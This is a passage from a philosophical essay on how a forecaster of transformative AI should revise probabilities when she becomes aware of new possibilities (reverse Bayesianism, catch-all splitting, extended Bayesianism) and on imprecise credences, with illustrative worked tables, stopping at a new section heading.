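Suppose a colleague mentions to the hypothetical forecaster that governments might agree by treaty to halt the training of larger AI models, and that she had never considered this. No government has proposed such a treaty, so she has learned only that it is possible. She will probably still want to change her forecast.

She can't use Bayes' rule to do it. The rule applies when someone learns that a proposition A is true, and it sets the new credence in any proposition B to

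P(B given A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A).

To condition on A, she would need to already have a credence in A, but she has no credence, not even zero, in any proposition about a treaty. Conditioning also cannot add states to her list, as the colleague has just done, because it only discards the states in which A is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

Steele and Stefánsson split Bayes' rule into two requirements. After learning that A is true, a person must be certain of A, and her credences conditional on A must not change. The second requirement, called rigidity, is conservative because she changes only what the new information directly affects. Most proposals for revising credences after becoming aware of a new possibility are meant to preserve this conservatism, even though the person hasn't learned that anything is true.

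### Expansion and refinement

Awareness can grow by expansion, where a person adds a state incompatible with every state she had considered, or by refinement, where she splits events she had already considered. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered only whether the current rent will rise. Realising that the landlord might sell the rented flat is an expansion. If the tenant instead realises that interest rates matter, that is a refinement, because every old state now divides into one where rates rise and one where they don't.

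Adding the treaty expands the forecaster's state space if she has listed only progress on present methods and a stall for lack of computing power or money. If she also has a row for "something not on the list", she can split the treaty off from that row, which refines the state space.

### Keeping the old ratios

Economists and philosophers have mostly discussed one rule for both cases, reverse Bayesianism. It requires that growing awareness leave the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. If P stands for her credences before the change and P⁺ for those after it, then

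P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B) = P(A) ÷ P(B)

for any two incompatible old possibilities A and B with probabilities above zero.

The name comes from Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013. They derive the rule from preferences, much as Savage derived probabilities, but they use a version of expected utility theory that takes lotteries with known odds as given. At each level of awareness the person satisfies the usual axioms. Two further axioms connect the levels:

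- Invariant risk preferences. Her ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts she is considering.
- Awareness consistency. When her state space expands, her preferences between acts, conditional on the old states, don't change.

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid later showed that the first of these is redundant, so awareness consistency does most of the work.

Without a catch-all, the forecaster's credences in progress and a stall are 62.5% and 37.5%. A ticket that pays $60 if progress decides the date is worth $37.50 to her, and so is a ticket that pays $100 if a stall decides it. Suppose she then thinks of a treaty. Neither ticket pays anything under a treaty, so awareness consistency requires her to remain indifferent between them. Her credences in progress and a stall must therefore stay in the ratio of 5 to 3. If she gives the treaty 20%, the other two become 50% and 30%, and each ticket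 is now worth $30.

Suppose she also thinks that AI would have a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 despite a halt. Her illustrative credences change as follows:

| What mainly decides the date | Arrival by the end of 2035 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on present methods | 50% → 40% | 12.5% → 10% |
| A stall for lack of computing power or money | 15% → 12% | 22.5% → 18% |
| A halt by treaty | new: 2% | new: 18% |
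| Total | 65% → 54% | 35% → 46% |

Her forecast drops by 11 points although she has no new evidence about chips, money or governments.

The first four cells all shrink by a fifth, as the rule requires. But the odds of arrival by 2035 against later or never change from 65:35 to 54:46, even though she had both of those propositions in mind before. To keep these odds too, she would have to think that a halt itself left a 65% chance of arrival by 2035. So she has to apply the rule to combinations of cause and date, and accept that the odds between the dates will change. Her conditional forecast stays the same. Given that progress or a stall decides the date, the chance of arrival by 2035 is still 52 ÷ 80, or 65%.

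She also needs some basis other than the rule for giving the treaty 20%. If she gave it 5%, her forecast would be about 62%, and if she gave it 50%, her forecast would be 37.5%, yet both revisions keep the old ratios. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) stresses this gap and raises a second worry, that the rule relies heavily on the old ratios just when the person has discovered that the list behind them was incomplete.

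### Splitting the catch-all

Suppose the forecaster had reserved a 20% probability for an unlisted development determining when transformative AI arrives, and had given a 40% chance of arrival by 2035 in that case. She can then take the treaty's probability from the 20%. For example, she might move half of it, 10 percentage points, to the treaty.

| What mainly decides the date | Credence (illustrative) | Contribution if the remainder implies 70% | Contribution if it implies 40% |
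|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on present methods | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| A stall for lack of computing power or money | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| A halt by treaty | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Something still not on the list | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Forecast for the end of 2035 | | 60% | 57% |

To keep her forecast at 60%, she must now give a 70% chance of early arrival to developments that she still can't describe. She gave the whole catch-all 40%, so if one half gets 10%, the other half must get 70% for the average to stay at 40%.

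Whether she should accept this depends on how she arrived at the 40%. She may have judged the unlisted developments to be a mix of obstacles and shortcuts, in which case removing an obstacle makes AI by 2035 more likely under those that remain. But she may have chosen 40% only because she had no better figure for a development she couldn't describe, and that is equally true of the developments still unlisted. In that case she will keep the 40%, and her forecast falls to 57%. The probability that something unlisted decides the date and AI arrives by 2035 then falls from 8% to 5%, while the probabilities in the cells for progress and a stall stay the same. If that combination counts as an old possibility, she has violated reverse Bayesianism.

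The discovery may also persuade her that she has overlooked more than she thought. Suppose she keeps 20% for the remainder in addition to the treaty's 10%. The probabilities of progress and a stall must then shrink to 43.75% and 26.25%. If she puts the chance of transformative AI at 40% given the remainder, her overall forecast is 54.5%.

### Savage's theorem with changing awareness

*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) extends Savage's theory to a person whose sets of possible states and outcomes can change from one context to another. Either set may be missing something. For example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear plant on an island might overlook tsunamis, or might think of "a tsunami" as a single possibility without asking which direction it would come from.

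Dietrich states six axioms modelled on Savage's first six, some of which compare preferences across contexts. A person satisfies them exactly when she maximises expected utility in every context and follows three rules as her awareness changes:

- The utilities of outcomes that she conceives in both contexts change at most in their zero point and unit.
- The probabilities of events that she conceives in both contexts change in proportion.
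- Enough events keep the same probability throughout, such as the results of coin tosses, to divide the possibilities as finely as needed.

With only one context, the axioms reduce to Savage's and the result is his theorem.

The second rule, which closely matches reverse Bayesianism, comes largely from a stronger sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a person's choice between two acts doesn't change when she reconceives the states in which they have the same consequences. The forecaster's $60 and $100 tickets both pay nothing outside the two old developments, so her choice between them doesn't depend on whether she thinks of the rest as one possibility, as several, or not at all.

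Savage's sixth axiom requires a person to have infinitely many states in mind at once. Dietrich requires only that the person be able to refine those states when needed, for instance by adding more coin tosses, which is much closer to what a real forecaster can do.

The drawback is that the theorem barely constrains the probability of the catch-all. "Something not on the list" as a single row, and the same row divided into a treaty and a remainder, count as different events because the forecaster conceives of them differently. The proportional rule doesn't connect their probabilities, so the axioms permit 60%, 57% or 54.5%. Dietrich gives the example of someone who thinks a war between two countries is likely until they consider that one country would have to attack the other, and find each attack implausible. Dietrich describes a stricter rule that would require the same probability under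 both descriptions, as Savage's theory does, but the six axioms don't imply it.

The theorem also assumes that awareness of outcomes and awareness of states don't constrain each other. This assumption may fail for transformative AI, because someone who first thinks of a treaty will probably think of life under it at the same moment, and may be unable to conceive of one without the other.

### Evidence that no one foresaw

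A forecaster often learns of a new possibility and receives new evidence at the same time. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) covers this case with a rule called extended Bayesianism. The forecaster first extends her old credences, without changing any of them, to the finer list of possibilities, and then applies Bayes' rule as usual.

In Piermont's example, a patient gives disease A a probability of 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. The doctor calls to say that C turns out to have two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests rule out C2. If the patient splits C equally, C1 and C2 get 1/8 each. Removing C2 leaves a total of 7/8, and dividing by that total gives new probabilities of 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as likely as B, because the tests rule out no part of either. How far C falls depends on how the patient splits it, which the rule doesn't specify, so the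 probability of A could end up anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3.

The forecaster might learn at the same time that governments had been negotiating a halt and that the talks have collapsed for good. She splits her catch-all as in the table above, with 70% for the remainder, and then removes the treaty. The 90 points left include 59 for arrival by 2035, so her forecast rises from 60% to almost 66%. She is right to be more confident, because her catch-all had been allowing for an obstacle that is now gone, even though she had never thought of it.

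Reverse Bayesianism about refinements is the special case in which the evidence rules nothing out. At the other extreme, the evidence may rule out part of every old possibility. Suppose engineers demonstrate a kind of computer that the forecaster had never imagined and that is compatible with every cause and date on her list. Once she has the concept, she must decide how probable such a machine was in the states where AI arrives by 2035 and in the others. Answers of 90% and 10% raise her forecast from 60% to 93%, while answers of 10% and 90% lower it to 14%. Extended Bayesianism permits both, and forbids her only from assigning positive probability to something she had previously given zero.

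Piermont calls such evidence a paradigm shift and thinks it reasonable that the rule then constrains the new forecast so little, because the old credences have no bearing on how to interpret the evidence. But a forecaster can therefore follow the rule and still change her forecast to almost any probability after a big enough surprise.

### Counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism

Steele and Stefánsson argue that when rational people become aware of a new possibility, they sometimes change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Nineteenth-century physicists had views about whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. When they learned of Einstein's special theory of relativity, they had reason to change how probable they thought one answer was relative to the other. In another example, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening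 when the partner had claimed to be working late, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. When another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party, an affair seems less likely relative to a warm friendship than it did before.

In both examples, as in the forecaster's change from 65:35 to 54:46, the new possibility fits one old proposition better than another. A defender of reverse Bayesianism can fall back on a weaker principle, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. It requires only that credences conditional on "how things were before" stay the same. The forecaster meets this requirement, since the 65% is unchanged conditional on either progress or a stall occurring.

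Their third example is also a counterexample to the weaker principle. Someone is going to a cinema that shows only foreign-language films and wonders whether tonight's will be a thriller or a comedy, and whether it will be in French or German. They then realize that the difficulty of the language will also matter, because they speak both languages badly. They already know that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and probably chooses films with easy dialogue, and they associate easy dialogue with thrillers.

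To put invented numbers on it, suppose they began with 50% for a thriller. On reflection they give easy dialogue 80%, and a thriller 70% if the dialogue is easy and 30% if it is hard. The probability of a thriller is now

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.62.

The ratio of thriller to comedy has gone from 50:50 to 62:38. Every film was already either a thriller or a comedy, so "how things were before" includes every possibility, and Awareness Rigidity requires the probability of a thriller to stay at 50%. The filmgoer's change still seems reasonable.

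The same could happen to the forecaster. She might realise for the first time that it matters whether AI systems can check one another's research. If she already knew from experience that they often can, and thinks this favours an early date, she should raise her 60% even though she has observed nothing new.

In an example from Anna Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020), you believe that the tails side of a fair ten-pence coin always shows a lion, so you give 50% to heads and 50% to a lion. You then become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge 10% and keep the old ratio of heads to lion, as reverse Bayesianism requires, heads and lion each get 45%, and you believe that a fair coin lands heads less than half the time. The 10% should come from the lion alone. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction on reverse Bayesianism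 will give the right results.

Defenders of the rule can reply, among other things, that a sentence such as "the film is a thriller" expresses a different proposition after awareness has grown, so no old ratio has changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc. This reply would also make the rule useless to a forecaster who wants to know what probability to give the same sentence about 2035 after awareness has grown.

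Another reply is that these people have discovered a mistake. The suspicious partner had weaker evidence of an affair than they thought, and the filmgoer had evidence for a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson accept this description but point out that each discovered their mistake by becoming aware of something new. It is also unclear why anyone should preserve the ratios between probabilities they now consider flawed.

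The defender can also divide each change into two steps. First the person becomes aware of the new possibility and the ratios stay the same, and then the person learns something that changes the ratios. This works well when a new idea comes with new information, as in Piermont's cases, but badly for the filmgoer, who knew about the owner's taste from the beginning and so learns nothing in the second step.

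Steele and Stefánsson keep a restricted version. If the growth in awareness favours neither of two old propositions, and the credence in each, conditional on how things were before, stays the same, then the ratio of the credences in the two propositions also stays the same. Steele and Stefánsson admit that this follows from the definitions and can guide only someone who already knows whether the new possibility is relevant. The forecaster can still use it as a check. If she changes the ratio of her credence in progress to her credence in a stall after hearing about the treaty, she should be able to say why the treaty is relevant to that comparison.

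Schipper's own proposal allows for doubt about the old ratios. Suppose someone is 90% confident in one set of probabilities and 10% confident in another, and always uses the set they are most confident in. When they become aware of a new possibility, there might be ten equally good ways to extend the first set to the longer list, with 9% confidence in each, but only one way to extend the second, with 10%. They would then switch to the second set, and to an onlooker they would seem to have abandoned the old ratios. The switch happens because they use only the leading set. Someone who averaged the sets, weighted by confidence, would keep the same average probabilities for the old events.

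### Whether all awareness growth is refinement

*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) defends orthodox Bayesianism, on which the state space contains every possibility, whether or not anyone has thought of it. In its example, someone who has never heard of short stories wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. The rules of probability require a credence in "a novel or poems", and therefore also in its negation, "something else". When this person learns that short stories exist, they split "something else" into short stories and the rest. They can now tell more possibilities apart, but the state space hasn't grown.

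Critics object that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a catch-all such as "some other theory". De Canson replies that a person can know a good deal about a catch-all. If a book is a gift from someone who loves experimental literature, it is quite likely to be something other than a novel or poems. Physicists who know how many past theories failed can be fairly confident that the right one has yet to be proposed. A layperson told that the leading candidates in fundamental physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand neither, and so find them as hard to assess as "some other theory".

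Leaving out the catch-all has an awkward consequence, which de Canson raises against Steele and Stefánsson in *On Algebra Relativisation*. If the state space contains only the possibilities a person can describe, their probabilities must add up to 1. The forecaster would then give 62.5% to progress and 37.5% to a stall, so she should be willing to bet her life that one of them will decide the date. But failing to think of a third possibility doesn't commit her to believing that there is none.

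Steele and Stefánsson allow a catch-all in the state space for people who suspect that they have missed a possibility. De Canson thinks anyone who doesn't positively believe their list is complete should include one, even if they don't suspect an omission. She also suggests a compromise in which the state space contains whatever the person takes to be possible, including possibilities they can't put into words. De Canson has the better argument, at least for AI, because hardly any forecaster would claim to have listed everything that might determine when transformative AI arrives.

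But this doesn't settle what the forecaster should do about the treaty. Orthodox Bayesianism requires her credences to be coherent at each moment and tells her how to update them when she learns that a proposition is true, but splitting a row doesn't teach her that anything is true. So either her credences in old events must stay the same until evidence comes in, or the orthodox rules leave her free to change them. If they must stay the same, the remainder of her catch-all has to imply 70%, and the filmgoer must keep giving a thriller 50%. If she is free to change them, she may choose 60%, 57% or 54.5%. The cinema example was already a refinement, so treating all awareness growth as refinement doesn't remove the difficulty. De Canson separates the question of how to represent awareness growth from the question of how to regulate it, and her argument is mainly about the first.

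### What coherence over time can still require

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general conservative rule for growing awareness. They also read Bayes' rule modestly, as describing what it is for credences to be stable when someone learns something. On that reading, a forecaster who goes from 60% to 57% on hearing about the treaty has less stable credences than one who stays at 60%. She may regret the change if she has already made plans, but she isn't irrational.

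A bookmaker could profit from her change of mind. He sells her a $1 ticket on arrival by 2035 for $0.60, mentions the treaty, and buys the ticket back for $0.57. But he has to know of a possibility she has missed and how she will react to it, and losing money to someone better informed is not a sign of incoherence. If her forecast fell nearly every time anyone mentioned something new, however, the bookmaker would need to know only that pattern, which she could notice herself. By the test that Steele and Stefánsson apply to the catch-all, she should then lower her forecast at once, until she expects new ideas to leave it unchanged on average.

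She can also make sure that the order in which she learns of new possibilities doesn't affect her forecast. With Bayes' rule, learning two facts leads to the same credences in either order. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't guarantee this for new possibilities. Suppose she starts at 65% with no catch-all, and gives each new possibility 20% while keeping the ratios among her old credences. Transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 under the treaty and a 95% chance after an unexpected scientific discovery. If she learns of the treaty first, her forecast goes from 65% to 54% and then to 62.2%. If she learns of the discovery first, it goes to 71% and then to 58.8%.

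Her mistake was to give 20% to whichever development came last. If she thinks each new development deserves a quarter of the combined weight of the two original ones, the original pair has weight 4 and each new development has weight 1. The second new development should then get one sixth, and her forecast is 60.8% in either order. More generally, she can ask what she would have forecast if both new developments had been on her list from the start.

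Piermont proves that if each revision in a series satisfies extended Bayesianism, and the forecaster never learns anything she had already ruled out, then all her credences, early and late, follow by ordinary conditioning from a single probability distribution over her final list of possibilities. Her history then looks as if she had been an orthodox Bayesian throughout. A fall from 60% to 57% on merely hearing of the treaty would not fit this pattern, because she ruled nothing out. But an onlooker constructs the distribution afterwards, and if her surprises cut across the old possibilities, some distribution will fit almost any history. Finding one is therefore a weak test for a forecaster whose surprises are large.

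She can make her revisions easier to judge by publishing her list of possibilities with each forecast. When her forecast drops from 65% to 54%, readers who see that it is still 65% given progress or a stall will know that she added a possibility and didn't change her mind about the old ones.

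## Giving a range of probabilities instead of one number

The invented forecaster's 60% depends partly on q, the chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 if an unlisted development decides the date. She has little basis for setting q at 40% or any other figure. If she keeps her 20% catch-all but leaves q unspecified, her forecast becomes a range from 52% (if q is 0) to 72% (if q is 1).

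Philosophers call this kind of belief an imprecise credence and represent it by a set of coherent probability functions. An ordinary credence is the special case in which the set has only one function. Her set has one function for every value of q. They all assign 50% to progress, 30% to a stall and 20% to the catch-all, and differ only in what the catch-all implies. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, defines the lower probability of an event as the greatest number that none of the functions goes below, and the upper probability as the smallest number that none exceeds.

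The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. According to Mahtani's survey chapter, also titled *Imprecise Probabilities*, whatever all the members agree on is true of the person's belief. The forecaster therefore thinks arrival by 2035 is more likely than heads on a fair coin. But there is no answer to whether she thinks it is more or less likely than an event with a known chance of 60%, or equally likely, because the members disagree.

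The lower and upper probabilities don't fully describe the set. Halpern compares two bags of 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. In the first, at most 50 are blue and at most 50 are yellow. In the second, there are exactly as many blue marbles as yellow ones. The lower and upper probabilities of every event are the same for both bags. But once someone learns that a marble drawn from the bag isn't red, the probability that it's blue is anything from 0% to 100% for the first bag and exactly 50% for the second. So if the forecaster publishes only "52% to 72%", her readers can't work out how she should revise that range when she learns something new.

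### The case for indeterminate beliefs

A forecaster might give a range because she has an exact credence, such as 61.3%, but can't find it by introspection. If her belief is indeterminate, there is no exact credence to find. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that many beliefs should be indeterminate because evidence and good principles of reasoning sometimes fail to single out a number. He considers any more exact choice arbitrary. The forecaster can support her 80% for progress with recent trends. But if she has no idea how to weigh unlisted obstacles against unlisted shortcuts, thinking harder about her own opinions won't give her a value for q.

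DiGiovanni distinguishes a person's beliefs from her betting odds and from the probabilities that an observer could use to explain her behaviour. If a contest forces the forecaster to name a single price for a ticket that pays $1 if transformative AI arrives by 2035, she may name $0.60 without believing that the probability is 60%. If she later buys such tickets at $0.55 and sells them at $0.65, an onlooker could explain her trades by assuming that her credence is 60%. Neither the price she named nor the onlooker's explanation gives her a reason to believe that the probability is 60%. For the same reason, she could learn only a limited amount about her beliefs from Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities from choices.

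Slightly improving one of two options can reveal whether a belief is exact or indeterminate. Suppose a forecaster can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if transformative AI arrives and a lottery ticket that pays $1 with a known chance of 60%. If her credence in arrival is exactly 60%, she is indifferent, and raising the lottery's chance to 61% makes her prefer it. If her credence is a range with an upper end of 72%, she still has no settled preference at 61%. The probability functions that make up her range all favour the lottery only when its chance is above 72%.

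DiGiovanni goes on to argue that people can't compare the total consequences of their actions over the whole future, which requires knowing far more than when transformative AI will arrive. The part of his argument that bears on timelines comes earlier, where he reasons that beliefs should be indeterminate because any exact number would be arbitrary. In *AMA*, a public question session held in July 2026, someone asked which probability functions belong in the set. He suggested setting credences much as other Bayesians do, but including all the candidate distributions wherever the choice among them seems arbitrary.

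The questioner pressed DiGiovanni with a case from the philosopher James Joyce. Someone draws a coin with a grey side and a black side from an urn, and for every coin in the urn that favours grey, another favours black by the same amount. The coin's bias could be almost anything, yet 50% seems the right credence in grey because the possibilities are symmetrical. By analogy, the forecaster might set q at 50% and forecast 62%. DiGiovanni agreed about the urn, but replied that people can have reasons to think unknown possibilities favour one side even if they can't name any of those possibilities. His reply seems right for timelines, because the forecaster doesn't know that every unlisted obstacle is paired with an equally likely shortcut, as the coins in the urn are known to be paired.

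Another participant suggested that unforeseen events in the next 10 to 50 years, a period that includes 2035, might matter little enough for people to assign ordinary probabilities. DiGiovanni thinks calendar time is a poor guide, because advanced AI could compress a century of unfamiliar developments into a decade. But this objection is weaker for forecasts of when transformative AI arrives than for forecasts of what happens afterwards, since most of the acceleration would come after arrival.

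In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton gives the example of a friend who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, so Clifton concludes that they already accept some imprecision and can only argue about how much. A commenter objected that 0.5 is just as exact. On this view, the longer number sounds silly because giving it implies that further information would hardly change it. The forecaster could likewise say 62% and add that she might revise this to anywhere between 52% and 72% once she knows what the unlisted developments are, which would give readers much of the information that a range does.

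Critics of exact credences reply that the forecaster would make the same choices today whether her 62% was firm or easily changed. In experiments with urns, many people prefer bets with known odds whichever side of a question they bet on. The forecaster would show this pattern if she preferred a lottery with a 62% chance to a bet on arrival by 2035, and a lottery with a 38% chance to a bet against it. No single credence p allows both preferences, because p would have to be below 62% and 1 − p below 38%, but the two must add up to 100%. With the set, she can have both preferences if she judges each bet by its worst case, which is 52% for arrival and 28% against. Whether such preferences are rational is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which they were rarer than usually assumed.

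### Choosing the edges

If a single number is arbitrary, the endpoints of a range may be too. The forecaster didn't have to choose a value for q, since she let it take every possible value, but she did choose the 20% for the catch-all. If she allows anything from 10% to 30% and keeps her other estimates, her range becomes 45.5% to 75.5%. She then needs a reason to stop at 30% rather than 31%.

DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints are arbitrary, but replies that the principles people reason by are vague, so any exact description of their beliefs will draw a sharp line where there isn't one. Someone who gives a single number makes a further arbitrary choice within the range. This is a fair defence of the range as a rough description, but it doesn't help when a decision depends on an endpoint. Suppose a foundation will fund a programme only if the lower probability of arrival by 2035 is above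 50%. Allowing the catch-all's probability to reach 30% would then stop the grant.

Weighting the values inside the range wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the forecaster would have to choose the weights. If she weighted all values of q equally, she would get 62% again.

The ends of a range may also reflect something other than belief. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, considers people who judge each option by the worst expected result that any probability function in their set gives it. If two such people value outcomes the same way, the one with the larger set is more averse to uncertainty. So if one forecaster acts on 52% to 72% and another on 57% to 67%, we can't tell from their choices alone whether the second has better evidence or minds uncertainty less. Suspicion can also widen a range of prices. Someone with a credence of exactly 62% might buy tickets on arrival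 for at most $0.52 and sell them for at least $0.72, for fear that whoever wants to trade knows more.

### Refusing a certain gain

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that people who give a range of probabilities instead of one number can turn down a guaranteed gain. Chandler describes Elga's example in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Someone learns in advance that she will be offered two bets in a row. One loses 10 if some event happens and wins 15 if it doesn't. The other has these payoffs reversed, so taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga claims that no perfectly rational person would refuse both bets, but that someone who gives a range may.

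His payoffs wouldn't catch the forecaster, because the bet that wins 15 on arrival by 2035 looks good to her even at 52%. These would:

| Bet | AI arrives by the end of 2035 | It doesn't | Expected value at 52% | At 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$7 | +$13 | +$2.60 | −$1.40 |
| B | +$8 | −$12 | −$1.60 | +$2.40 |
| Both | +$1 | +$1 | +$1 | +$1 |

For any single credence, the expected values of the two bets add up to $1, so at least one must be positive. With the range, each bet has a negative expected value under some function in her set. If a choice is permissible whenever it has the highest expected value under at least one function, she may refuse A because of the functions near 72% and then refuse B because of those near 52%.

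Chandler answers that Elga values each bet as if the other didn't exist, even though the forecaster knows both are coming. Suppose she looks ahead and judges her options by their worst case. If she has taken A, she will take B, because holding both guarantees her $1, while A alone could be worth −$1.40. If she has refused A, she will refuse B and end up with nothing. She therefore takes both bets and gains $1. Chandler proves that anyone who follows the worst-case rule will accept at least one of Elga's bets if they trust themselves to choose rationally later, remember what they did and expect their belief about the event not to change.

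Chandler also proves that more permissive rules still fail this test. If the forecaster may follow any function in her set and can't predict which one she will follow later, she can still turn down both bets. Elga would also object to the forecaster who goes by the worst case, because he thinks it makes no sense for someone who cares only about money to accept B just because she has already accepted A. But A makes B safer for someone who wants to limit her worst expected result, so letting her choice about B depend on A isn't an obvious mistake. Seamus Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, similarly argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that imprecise believers can make reasonable sequences of choices. Elga's example is a good reason to be careful about which decision rule to use with a range, but it doesn't rule out having a range.

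### News that widens the range

The usual way to revise a set is to apply Bayes' rule to every function in it. Suppose again that the models released in 2028 improve much less than the forecaster had hoped, a result to which she had given a 20% chance under progress and a 60% chance under a stall. If r is its chance under the catch-all, and the news affects the date only by changing the probabilities of the causes, each function now gives arrival by 2035 a probability of

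(0.152 + 0.20 × r × q) ÷ (0.28 + 0.20 × r).

If r can be anything from 10% to 90%, the new range is 33% to 72%, almost twice as wide as before. If the models had improved as she hoped, the range would have been 53% to 78%, which is also wider than before.

In dilation, the extreme form of this effect, a belief becomes less exact whatever the person learns. For example, the forecaster returns in 2036 after years without news, and a friend tells her only that something not on her list decided the date. Her probability that transformative AI arrived by the end of 2035 now has the same range as q, from 0% to 100%. The friend, who knows whether it arrived by then, writes "it arrived" on one side of a fair coin and "it didn't" on the other, putting the true statement on heads. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "it arrived" facing up.

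She now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if transformative AI arrived in time. Each function therefore gives heads the same probability it gave arrival, so one that gave arrival 80% now gives heads 80%. Her credence in heads has gone from exactly 50% to a range of 0% to 100%. The same would have happened if "it didn't" had landed facing up. This looks absurd, since she seems to have learned nothing about how a fair coin fell.

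Mahtani reports two replies. One is that the writing is evidence about how the coin landed. If the forecaster had been nearly certain that AI had arrived, then seeing "it arrived" would have made her nearly certain of heads. As it is, she can't tell whether the writing favors heads or tails, or how strongly. The other reply is that the imprecision was there from the start, in her credence in heads given that "it arrived" lands facing up. The replies make dilation much less strange, but a forecaster with a range still can't count on new evidence to narrow it.

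Sometimes evidence doesn't move a range at all. Mahtani describes someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and starts with a range of 0% to 100% for heads on the 25th toss. After 24 heads the range can still be 0% to 100%, because the set contains probability functions that barely change after any run of heads. The forecaster would have the same problem if she tried to learn q from history.

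To learn anything, she must leave out the functions that change least in response to evidence. Suppose that in three of five past cases an unexpected kind of development brought a technology forward. If every function gives its starting value for q the weight of two more cases, q lies between 3/7 and 5/7, and her forecast narrows to between 61% and 66%. If each starting value has the weight of ten cases, the forecast lies between 56% and 69%. Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise credences avoids the problem, but she still has to choose her set from that class.

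### Possibilities missing from every function

Each function in the set assigns probabilities to the same list of events, so adding functions does not add possibilities. The forecaster's range can express unawareness only because the list includes the catch-all.

Suppose a colleague of hers believes that only progress or a stall could decide the date. He gives progress a probability between 30% and 80% and a stall the rest, and he agrees with her that AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 under progress and a 40% chance under a stall. His lowest forecast is 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 40%, or 52%, and his highest is 0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 40%, or 72%. His published range is the same as hers, even though he is unsure only about how likely each of the two possibilities is.

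The difference appears when they learn that governments might halt the training of larger models by treaty. Suppose both give the treaty a 10% chance, and transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 if the treaty happens. The forecaster takes the treaty's 10% from her catch-all, and her range narrows to between 53% and 63%. Her colleague has no catch-all, because every function in his set assigns all its probability to progress or a stall. He has to build a new set. If he scales down his old probabilities in proportion, his range becomes 48% to 66%, which is partly outside the range he published.

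Some researchers measure how incomplete a person's evidence on a question is by adding the lower probabilities of an event and its negation and subtracting the total from 1. The result is always zero for a single credence. It is 1 − 0.52 − 0.28, or 20%, for the forecaster, which is the size of her catch-all. It is also 20% for her colleague, so this measure can't detect unawareness either.

### What makes a range coherent

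The Dutch book argument for exact credences assumes that a person names one price at which she will buy or sell a bet. Halpern explains that if she may name a lower price for buying and a higher one for selling, as share dealers do, she is rational exactly when her prices are the lower and upper probabilities of some set of probability functions. The forecaster meets this standard if she buys tickets that pay $1 if transformative AI arrives by 2035 for at most $0.52 and sells them for at least $0.72.

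She can extend the ranges to her whole table of dates. Suppose the listed developments contribute 52, 15 and 13 points to the three rows, and the catch-all's 20 points could be divided among them in any way.

| Arrival of transformative AI | Lower probability (illustrative) | Upper probability (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2035 | 52% | 72% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 15% | 35% |
| Later or never | 13% | 33% |
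| Total | 80% | 140% |

If a list of possibilities covers every case without overlap, single probabilities for them must add up to 100%. With ranges, the lower ends must total at most 100% and the upper ends at least 100%. A forecaster whose lower ends for three possibilities were 60%, 30% and 20% would be willing to pay $1.10 in total for three tickets, one on each possibility, and would lose 10 cents because only one ticket could pay out $1.

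Some probability function within her ranges must also reach each end of each range. If she raised the upper probability of the first row to 80% and left the rest alone, no such function could reach 80%, because the other two rows have a combined probability of at least 28%. She would then refuse to sell a ticket on arrival by 2035 for less than $0.80, yet buy tickets on the other two rows for a total of $0.28, which amounts to selling the first for $0.72. Her prices would be inconsistent, though they wouldn't guarantee her a loss.

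The lower probability of an event and the upper probability of its negation add up to 1, as 52% and 48% do here. For two mutually exclusive events, the lower probability that either happens is at least the sum of their lower probabilities. When credences are exact, this inequality becomes the ordinary addition rule.

It is therefore easier for a range to be coherent than for a single number. Someone who gives 0% to 100% for everything uncertain is coherent and can't lose money to a bookmaker, but gives readers no information. A range can also include answers that would contradict each other as exact probabilities. *Imprecise Probability I*, an online essay, uses this to explain why people asked for the number of years until AI reaches a milestone give earlier dates than people asked for probabilities. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer was a 50% chance of machine intelligence within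 20 years when respondents supplied the years, and a 30% chance when they supplied the probability. A respondent whose range was 30% to 50% could give either answer, but the range alone doesn't explain why asking for years produces the higher one.

Giving a range also frees the forecaster from one of the demands of Savage's theory that she couldn't meet, which was to rank every pair of conceivable acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an approach that lets her leave some pairs unranked. It considers every way of completing her ranking that satisfies the axioms, derives a probability function from each, and takes the resulting set as her belief. But every completed ranking still covers acts over the same list of states, so the approach doesn't add any state she has left out.

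## Binmore's muddled strategies

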